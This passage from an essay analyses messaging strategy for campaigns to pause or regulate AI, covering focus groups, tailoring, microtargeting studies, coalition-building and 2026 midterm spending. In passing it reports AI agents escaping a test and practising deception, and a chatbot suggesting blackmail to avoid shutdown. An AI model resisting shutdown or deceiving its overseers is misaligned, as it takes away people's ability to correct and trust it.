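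Grouping people by attitude is also harder in practice than grouping them by party, because many American states record voters' party registration but nobody keeps a list of World Guardians. A campaign has to ask people enough questions to place them in a group or guess from what it already knows about them, and it will often guess wrong.

### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious, a firm that sells messaging advice, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, participants registered their reactions continuously as they listened.

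The July script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals but not conservatives. By August the details of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, so the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped treating the future risks as implausible scaremongering. These groups evidently didn't dismiss the break-in as an ordinary hacking story, though there had been reason to fear they would.

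The firm recommends one order of argument for all four groups:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising.
2. **Emerging problems:** the AI agents that escaped a test, hacked another company and practised deception.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening people by itself.
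4. **What the government should do:** have the Department of Energy test AI systems, make companies report worrying incidents and build in a "kill switch", tighten export controls on chips, let states pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

This is close to the combined message, which nobody has yet tested against jobs or extinction alone, and it uses a real incident to link the two. The firm had expected to need the everyday harms first, but was surprised that people also needed a real example before they found catastrophe plausible.

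Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and distrusted bureaucracy, so they preferred the specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". They worried more than liberals about China getting chips, and some conservative men feared that the United States would restrict itself while China remained unrestricted. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals thought companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

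The wording mattered too. In July, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly, because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. In August the firm said instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals.

None of this shows how much the break-in itself persuaded anyone, because the firm didn't randomly assign participants to hear about the executives or the break-in. Between the rounds, the firm also replaced "dumber" with "dehumanising" and began to acknowledge that the subject sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or the summer's news, could have helped. The firm's summary gives no sample size. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement across ten separate interviews.

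Dials measure immediate reactions, which may not last. Stone also used them, with a scale from 0 to 100, and found that hopeful messages with no named culprit or concrete plan did well in the moment but "collapsed on reflection" and divided people by party. Engagious describes the opposing, pro-technology script as full of weak arguments that participants didn't believe. An industry campaign would presumably drop those arguments and keep the one about China.

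The policies in the script were guardrails, and participants supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A pause is harder to justify without that worry, so the account of the break-in may matter more to a campaign for a pause than it did in this script. The firm could test this by showing a random half of each group a version with the executives and the other half a version with the break-in, keeping everything else the same, and then asking everyone about a pause.

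### Arguments from the audience's own values

Engagious looked for one script that would suit everybody. Moral reframing instead means arguing for the same policy from the values each audience already holds. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) trace much political deadlock to a "moral empathy gap" between liberals and conservatives, whose different moral concerns make it hard for them to understand each other.

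The idea is that advocates naturally argue from their own values, even when addressing people who don't share them, and that arguments built on the audience's values work better. The two researchers found support for both claims in six studies, on issues that included same-sex marriage, universal health care, military spending and making English the official language. In one, which Kodapanakkal and colleagues describe in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude*, conservatives read that same-sex couples are "proud and patriotic Americans". The reframed arguments seem to have worked by making the policy look compatible with the audience's values. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* extended the technique to the 2016 presidential election, using it to weaken liberals' and conservatives' support for their own party's candidate.

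A campaign for a pause might tell liberals that workers shouldn't bear the risks of billionaires' experiments, and conservatives that parents, not technology companies, should decide what shapes their children. No published experiment has compared such arguments for a pause.

Later results are less encouraging. Kodapanakkal and colleagues compared moral arguments about technologies with economic ones, which focused on cost. Both changed people's minds, about equally well according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*. But the moral arguments could also make people less willing to compromise. That could hurt a pause campaign that might have to settle for guardrails, because its supporters may refuse a deal on something they have learned to see as a matter of right and wrong.

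Moral reframing did poorly in its largest test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue with British adults about politics, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Models told to use moral reframing persuaded people significantly less than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to supply facts and evidence did best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, against 8.3 for the plain instruction.

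This isn't a direct replication, because the early studies used texts that researchers wrote for a known audience. The chatbot may be bad at moral reframing, or it may have discussed values where it could have given evidence. Still, a campaign with a strong factual case shouldn't cut much of it to fit in appeals to patriotism.

Campaigners may also be reluctant to use moral reframing. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use it. Those in favour thought it would work, while those against were mainly concerned about integrity, since it can mean arguing from values one doesn't hold. A secular campaigner who sends churches a sermon about human dignity runs the same risk, which grows if the churches see her messages to other groups.

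### What tailoring can add

Suppose a campaign has two messages in favor of a pause and is addressing equal numbers of conservatives and liberals. Message X raises support by 2 points among conservatives and 6 among liberals. Message Y raises it by 4 among conservatives and 3 among liberals.

| What the campaign sends | Conservatives | Liberals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to everyone | +2 | +6 | +4 |
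| Y to everyone | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |
| Y to conservatives, X to liberals | +4 | +6 | +5 |
| X to conservatives, Y to liberals | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |

Tailoring gains 5 points, against 4 for the best single message. The advantage is 1 point, or a quarter more. It comes entirely from the conservatives, because liberals get X either way:

gain = conservatives' share of the audience × (Y's effect on them − X's effect on them) = 0.5 × 2 = 1 point.

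If conservatives made up only a fifth of the audience, the gain from tailoring would fall to 0.4 points. If X worked better than Y in both groups, there would be no gain, however differently the groups responded to X. A campaign therefore has reason to tailor only if it finds that a different message works best in each group, not just that liberals like a message more than conservatives do.

Tailoring should also be compared with something a campaign might actually do, and no sensible campaign would send each group the wrong message on purpose. Someone selling targeted advertising could still compare the right message for each group with the wrong one, 5 points against 2.5, and claim that tailoring doubles the effect.

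Mistakes in sorting people quickly reduce the gain from tailoring. If the campaign misjudges a fifth of each group, conservatives gain 3.6 points and liberals 5.4, so the average drops from 5 to 4.5 and the advantage over sending everyone X is halved. If it misjudges two-fifths, tailoring does no better than sending everyone X. When a campaign has to guess who belongs to a segment, such as the World Guardians, a separate message is worthwhile only if that segment responds very differently from other people.

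### How chance can create the same gain

Now suppose that X and Y each raise everybody's support by 4 points, and the campaign tests each message on 250 conservatives and 250 liberals. Chance will decide which message comes out ahead in each group, so half the time the two groups will have different winners. Tailoring will then appear to beat the best single message, even though it has no real advantage.

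The imaginary gain reaches one point in about 21% of tests with 250 people per message in each group, and in about 7% of tests with 1,000.

The problem grows with the number of messages and groups, because the campaign has more lucky results to choose from. When all the messages are equally good, the average false gain is about

c × s × (1 − 1 ÷ √G)

where G is the number of equal groups and s is the standard error of one message's result in one group, √(0.25 ÷ people). The multiplier c reflects how far the luckiest of several results tends to stand above the average. It is 0.56 for two messages and 1.54 for ten.

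| Messages | Groups | People per message in each group | Total tested | Average false gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 5 | 250 | 12,500 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 20 | 250 | 50,000 | 3.8 points |

A consultant who tested ten messages on 20 segments could honestly report an impressive gain from 50,000 interviews even if tailoring made no difference. The solution is to choose the best message for each segment with one set of people and measure the gain with another, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

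### Experiments on targeted political advertisements

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested microtargeting, which means choosing a message for each person based on several of their characteristics. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people first saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The two policies were a universal basic income and the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person.

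The researchers then recruited over 5,000 new people. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw the one the model picked for them based on one to four of their characteristics, such as party, age or moral values. A control group saw only the basic information.

Targeting advertisements by a single characteristic could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. If the best advertisement raised support by 3 points, targeting would raise it by about 5. Adding more characteristics brought no further benefit, so the result supports dividing people by a single trait such as party, but not the finer divisions used in microtargeting.

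The 70% figure is at the favourable end of the findings. The benefit varied widely between the two policies, and was smaller still in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. The 70% is also a rough estimate, because about 5,000 people were split among at least four groups. An immigration bill divides the parties sharply, so it gives conservatives and liberals more reason to respond to different arguments than a pause might.

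Other evidence suggests that advertisements affect different people in much the same way, which would limit the benefit of targeting. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) notes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that political scientists have consistently found that political advertising has small and uniform effects.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment of a certain kind that a testing company, Swayable, had run for American campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covered 146 experiments, 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Because nobody could leave out the failures, the averages are more trustworthy than those from published studies alone.

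| Election | Average effect on vote choice | Typical spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The second column excludes differences due to sampling error. Advertisements 50% better than average were therefore quite common, so a campaign could gain a lot by finding one.

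Theory was little help in predicting which advertisements would work. Assistants coded each advertisement for its tone, messenger, emotions, use of facts and other features. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a feature predicting success consistently from one kind of election to another. The exception was pushiness. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both 2020 contests, but didn't reliably win votes. A feature that helped in one election usually did nothing or did harm in another. A pause campaign therefore has reason to doubt rules such as "conservatives respond to security".

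Hewitt and colleagues found broadly similar results for men and women and for supporters of each party. Advertisements varied in effectiveness about as much within each group, and their features predicted success about as badly. Tailoring could still help, because different advertisements may have worked best in different groups. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, and the researchers excluded advertisements about issues, so a pause campaign can rely more safely on the study's general lesson about testing than on its numbers.

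### Messages written for one person

Unlike an advertising agency, an AI model can write a new message for each reader. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. Most of the lead researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute or British universities. Participants discussed an issue with an AI model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after.

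The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Another was to train models on earlier conversations, along with participants' attitudes and nine personal details, such as age, sex and party. The third was to have a separate model use the same information to pick the most promising of several possible replies.

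On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of an ordinary persuasive conversation. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to use more facts added 2.3 points, over five times the average for personalisation. But the methods that made the models more persuasive, including this one, also made their claims less accurate.

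The small figure may understate the value of tailoring more broadly, because even without personal data a chatbot responds to what the person has just said. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and some of that advantage may come from answering people's own objections. A volunteer who listens on the doorstep can also answer objections without having data on the person beforehand.

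Two experiments with written AI messages also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's actual characteristics did no better than its best general message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but tailored ones weren't demonstrably better than a generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warned against reading their GPT-4 result as proof that tailoring can't work, since they had tested one model with one kind of instruction and thought later models might do better.

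Several studies find a benefit from tailored messages. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political ads matched to people's personalities kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned of the targeting. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people gave more to a politician whose message fitted their ideology, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were.

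Most of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small, consistent advantage for matched advertisements in four studies, but it measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were. AI Impacts' decoy argument about music shows how badly such ratings can mislead. The size of the advantage also depended on which advertisement the matched one replaced. In the researchers' simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000, while replacing the worst mismatch would persuade 11,405 more. Campaigns have to choose between tailored messages and the best single message, and neither figure compares those two options.

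### The price of finding out

To confirm the 1-point gain from messages X and Y, a campaign would need to test only conservatives, because liberals get X either way. It would show X to half of the conservatives and Y to the other half, and look for a 2-point difference. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take 9,800 people in each half, or 19,600 in total. Hewitt and colleagues assume costs of $2.50 per person tested and $15,000 to produce an advertisement, so the test and the second advertisement would cost about $64,000.

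In their simulations, a campaign facing the variation they found should spend roughly 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments. If the budget is half a million dollars, confirming this one gain would use up nearly all of that share. The same money could pay for making three advertisements and testing each on more than 2,500 people, which might well find a single message better than either X or Y.

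## How campaigns for and against a pause address different constituencies

American campaigns to restrain AI address at least five constituencies. They warn each one about a different harm, through a different messenger, and ask most of them to support something much milder than a pause.

| Constituency | Main messengers | Stated harm | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and family-values conservatives | Institute for Family Studies, church leaders | Chatbots that damage children and replace human relationships | Liability for harm to children, and freedom for states to regulate AI |
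| Nationalist populists | Steve Bannon | Irresponsible companies, and Chinese access to American technology | Cutting China off first, then restrictions at home |
| Labour and anti-corporate left | Bernie Sanders, unions | Mass job losses, and machines that nobody can control | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Parents | Child-safety groups | Products that are unsafe for children | No federal law that blocks state safety rules |
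| Communities near planned data centres | Residents, local candidates | The local costs of construction | Local bans or limits on data centres |

Only Sanders asks his audience to support a pause. Bannon has signed the call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, but on stage in September he treated China as the higher priority. The other three audiences hear about laws that would let companies keep developing more advanced AI. A campaigner who counts all five audiences as supporters of a pause is including many people whom nobody has asked about one.

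### What the five audiences hear

The Institute for Family Studies mainly opposes preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. By January 2026, when Toscano and Stone wrote their report for the institute, Republican leaders had twice failed to attach such a law to other bills. Toscano and Stone argue against preemption largely by pointing to risks to children. They describe AI companions that an app store rated suitable for four-year-olds, and quote a parent who said ChatGPT had convinced a teenage daughter to hate her family. In their survey, 63% of registered voters opposed letting children have AI friends.

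However, when asked what worried them about their children's future, more parents chose health (51%), crime (50%) and education (47%) than AI's effect on job prospects (38%). Toscano and Stone point out that this option covered only work, so it missed parents who fear chatbots' effects on children's minds. They found that 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, a demand that would also suit a union's campaign.

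Parents' groups have fought preemption too. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* announced a petition to let states enforce AI safety laws, supported by groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction. It cited a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement combines several claims, some of which hardly anyone would dispute, so the result probably overstates how many people care about states' powers.

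Sanders can't control how his message reaches conservatives. The conservative site Townhall reported his August letter under the headline *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (Bolt, 2026). That headline is broader than the bill Sanders announced three weeks later, which would pause only advanced AI. A Townhall reader might reasonably think he also wanted to stop work on AI for medical scanners.

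People can oppose data centres without having a theory about superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Annie Andrews, the Democrat in the state's Senate race, called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname linked Graham to something voters could picture, and Andrews won the race.

### How the Future of Life Institute brought rivals together

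In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a copy of a Verge article, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. Progressives who had tried to draft Sanders for president were in the same room as "MAGA talking heads".

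The wording that came out of the meeting addressed concerns held by nearly everyone there, so a pastor and a union organiser could both sign without adopting the other's reasons. The preamble to *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) warns of a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. It lists threats to national security, prosperity, civil liberties and democratic government, and to childhood, family, faith and community.

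The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive groups among the declaration's backers. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, was careful not to sound hostile to technology, saying that AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish" (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Dawn, 2026).

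The institute also paid for a poll of 1,004 likely voters, taken on 19 and 20 February. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the results depend heavily on how attractive the institute made the alternative. In its summary, the institute calls one rejected option "fast-and-loose development", a description that few people would choose.

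The coalition was a change of strategy for a movement that used to court the powerful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* says wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. Then discontent with AI companies spread among populists in both parties. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the newspaper that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

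Campaigns have a good practical reason to recruit from both parties, because a pause that one party passed could end when the other took power, and companies would have an incentive to wait it out. But Cumming overstated the agreement. As the Inquirer notes, the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, and Bannon and Sanders disagree about how to deal with China.

The institute's advertising to the public is milder still. Its "Protect What's Human" campaign began on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). All five states were electing a senator that November, which may be why the institute chose them. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that the institute was spending $1.2 million in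 North Carolina on television, streaming and online advertisements, including one called "Hands". The advertisements urged viewers to protect human relationships, values and jobs by supporting "commonsense safety standards", although the institute had called for a prohibition on superintelligence four months before the campaign began.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI mainly addresses people who might become activists. It organises volunteers and protests, and wants governments to agree on an international pause in training the most powerful systems. Of the three organisations' demands, this is the closest to a pause as defined here. PauseAI's constituency is also the smallest, because its volunteers have to care enough to protest, whereas the Future of Life Institute only needs viewers in North Carolina to agree.

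ControlAI lobbies legislators, especially in Britain, for binding rules and a prohibition on superintelligence. It also pays for videos that reach people who have never thought about the subject. It talks openly about extinction to both groups. The Future of Life Institute also fears extinction but emphasizes it much less in its advertisements.

Because of these differences, success for one group may not count as success for another. A ControlAI video with a million views may bring PauseAI no activists, and a pastor who signs the Future of Life Institute's declaration may not help ControlAI or PauseAI if he wants only safer chatbots.

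### Paying online creators, with and without telling viewers

Safety groups have mainly approached science educators and people who already make videos about AI. The Inquirer's report describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced creators. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI mostly in terms of work, to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

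The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting its digital media programme in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. ControlAI paid for an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science channel, and the episode had 1.8 million views. The Inquirer doesn't give the price of that episode or of ControlAI's other collaborations.

ControlAI sponsored the *SciShow* episode, but Hank Green, who made it, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions. A viewer who learned of the sponsorship could discount the episode, but would also find that Green had interviewed critics of the industry's hype without being paid for it.

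The industry has used creators too. Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, the main political fund of the companies and investors who want light regulation. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation into the nonprofit's campaign. Creators first posted about family routines or personal productivity and praised American AI. Later, marketing agencies offered some of them thousands of dollars a video to warn that Chinese AI threatened jobs, privacy and national security. In suggested scripts, they would make the point while cooking or looking after children.

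Some posts were labeled as advertisements, but the label did not always show who had paid. A viewer might assume that a food company or an app was behind a video about a busy mother's morning. Several creators declined the work because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

Poor disclosure also occurs in campaigns unrelated to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Katie Porter, a former congresswoman who ran for governor of California, had paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500. One received $25,000 for what appeared to be a single post and deleted it after journalists asked about it. California requires creators to disclose paid political posts. Porter paid an average of about $11,600 per creator. At that rate, the Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month would pay for only eight or nine creators.

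Even an honestly funded video can mislead through its title. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers AI safety, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. A viewer who saw only the new title could easily think that a chatbot had killed somebody.

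### The case against strict regulation

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", let China gain the lead in AI or delay the technology's benefits. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

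These donors want something narrower from Congress than those themes suggest, a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the spending as an effort to block state rules and punish the legislators who propose them. Build American AI promotes the same agenda through issue ads. Because it is a nonprofit and not a super PAC, it doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

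The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the optimistic case for AI to conservatives. In November 2025 it announced a three-year, $10 million project centred on "American workers, American leadership, and American values" (America First Policy Institute, 2025). Its accompanying policy document, *America First AI Agenda*, promises faster drug discovery, cures for disease and a revival of manufacturing. It also credits spending on AI with more than a percentage point of American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

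Both sides therefore talk about workers and families. Sanders warns workers that AI will take their jobs, while the America First Policy Institute tells them that AI will bring factories back to the United States. Science may be the industry's safest subject. When Toscano and Stone's survey presented statements anonymously, agreement with Altman's statement about scientific progress exceeded disagreement by 20 points, compared with 14 points for Sacks's statement about red tape and one point for Andreessen's about the moral duty to develop AI.

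The industry changed its message for towns that expect a data centre. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported on 31 August that Build American AI, an industry group with about $50 million in cash, would start campaigning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group said that construction "must benefit communities first" and praised the approach of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who wanted companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. The group usually argues for fewer rules, but it presumably supported this one because residents were angry about who would pay.

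The industry also attacks its critics' motives. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic pays for part of the safety campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, doesn't think campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he told the Inquirer there was a real risk that many people in the movement would be "too cozy" with them.

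### One demand and two committees

Anthropic funds Public First, a rival network that wants binding safety rules for the leading AI companies. The company gave a total of $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spent on AI politics in the midterms. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Dario Amodei gave another $1 million of his own.

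Like Leading the Future, Public First runs a separate committee for each party. The table shows how it put one demand to two audiences.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values |
| Concerns named in the title | Work and self-government | Moral and national values |
| Some of the candidates it backed | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel | Pete Ricketts, Carlos De La Cruz |
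| Policy | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies |

The nonprofit also tailored its messengers. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a project that began with more than $7 million of advertising supporting four Republican members of Congress who had backed guardrails, including Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. Gage described the aim as getting both parties to "own the issue".

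The names of Leading the Future's committees reveal less about what it thinks each party wants to hear. Its Democratic committee is called Think Big and its Republican one is called American Mission. A voter who saw an advertisement from either couldn't tell from the name that it had anything to do with AI.

### What the money bought in November 2026

Stan reported that AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Gage used a different tracker and found a total of $72.3 million. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that, more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's groups.

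The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation in his place.

After that the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing candidates in safe seats raises a group's success rate, as White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The main cryptocurrency super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

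Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections and lost all three, including Graham's race in South Carolina, on which it spent $4.8 million according to press reports. Two groups on the anti-corporate left, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent money against a total of ten candidates, all of whom lost. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio.

The ten losses are less impressive than they sound. If each candidate had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would have lost about one time in nine. But the races weren't independent, because nine of the candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. That national swing would have made them more likely to lose together.

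Party also explains most of Public First's results. In Gage's account of its main races, all four Democrats it backed won, while four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican and the industry group Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centres helped Democrats win. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. In one poll that let voters name any number of major factors, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. When The Argument allowed voters only two choices in June, 6% chose AI.

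The results of local votes on data centres were clearer. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, where Build American AI had just begun its campaign. The places that held votes were probably more hostile than average, because residents who don't mind a data centre have no reason to demand a ballot. Voters can also oppose a local data centre without wanting AI development to stop. Since neither large network campaigned for a pause, none of these results measures support for one.

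### Language that suits both ends of British politics

A campaign has less need to tailor its message if one message appeals to very different audiences. The research firm Diffusion looked for such messages in the British survey that sorted the public into six mindsets. *UK Compass* reports that describing AI regulation as reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only approach tested that appealed to voters for both the left-wing Greens and the populist-right Reform UK. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred the anti-billionaire language to a pro-business alternative.

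The language fits what people already think. In the same survey, 68% expected AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% expected it to help the working or middle class. When asked who would gain, one woman replied, "Not us. Just the billionaires."

In Diffusion's dial tests of five policy messages, the best ones named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Concrete proposals on copyright, infrastructure and worker protection scored between 71 and 76 out of 100. A demand to pause AI could follow the same pattern, with AI companies as the responsible party and a halt as the remedy, but Diffusion's published findings are about regulation rather than a pause.

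Respondents preferred anti-billionaire language when choosing between two descriptions, which doesn't show that either description changed anyone's mind. The British government would also have to enforce a pause, and 80% of respondents distrusted its ability to control AI. Someone who believes that billionaires control the government may agree with the message and still expect a pause to exempt the biggest companies.

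### Whether tailoring is dishonest

AI could harm children, take jobs and escape human control all at once, so a campaigner can talk to parents about chatbots and to electricians about wages without contradicting herself, provided that she believes both claims. People who object to tailoring suspect that campaigners who tell every audience a different story don't believe any of them.

It is harder to tailor messages about China, because Bannon would cut the Chinese off from American chips, while Sanders would negotiate a treaty with them. A campaign that promised nationalists the first and progressives the second would be presenting two different foreign policies as one pause. The Future of Life Institute avoided this in September by having both men speak at the same event, where each man's admirers could hear the other. The institute was open about the disagreement, but it didn't say which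 plan it would support.

A demand can also change without anyone noticing, because a pause may last until certain conditions are met. Suppose a campaign sends union members a letter that says "Pause AI until workers have a say in what replaces them" and sends churchgoing parents one that says "Pause AI until we know it is safe for our children." If Congress then passed a good child-safety law, the parents would expect the pause to end, but the union members would not. The campaign could fix this by putting the same full set of conditions in both letters and changing only the reasons.

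By that standard, Public First's two committees do well, since both want binding safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's record is more doubtful. It asked for a prohibition in its October 2025 statement and for safety standards in its North Carolina advertisements. Someone can sincerely want both, and the institute publishes both positions under its own name. But a viewer who supported the standards could fairly object if the institute later described her as part of a movement against superintelligence.

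One way to check tailored messages is to imagine each audience reading the other's version. Most parents who saw the letter to union members would find another reason to support the policy, or at worst a reason that didn't matter to them. Build American AI's lifestyle videos would probably fail this check, because their effect depends partly on viewers thinking that a mother is describing her own morning. Some of the creators were uncomfortable with the arrangement even though they knew who was paying. The group also offers benefits to towns near data centres and talks of supporting communities, while its sister organisation wants Congress to override their states' AI laws. These positions don't strictly conflict, because rules on construction and rules on AI are separate, but a resident who read both might feel that the message to her town had left out something important.

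Anti-billionaire language would be awkward for safety campaigners because the movement's most influential donors include Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. If a campaign used money from such donors to tell voters that AI serves billionaires, many would feel misled when they found out who had paid for the message, even if it were true.

Campaigners reply that they are translating their message, not deceiving people. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade, told the creators in Berkeley that if they used technical terms, "No one will understand you." He practises on strangers in bars and airports, telling them, "I think we might all die." His example is a good defence of plain language, because he simplifies the wording without dropping the claim. It is a weaker defence of an advertisement that sounds pleasant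 because it omits what worries its sponsor most.

It seems fair for a campaign to omit a reason for a policy when learning it wouldn't change voters' minds, since no thirty-second advertisement can include every reason and voters are entitled to support the policy for their own reasons. But if a parent would withdraw her support on learning that the sponsor's real aim was to halt the technology, the campaign should have told her. A campaign can check this cheaply by showing the full demand to a few hundred supporters and counting how many still agree.

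## Whether partisan endorsements split opinion on AI

A famous politician's support could cost a policy more votes than it wins. Applied to an AI pause, the argument has four steps:

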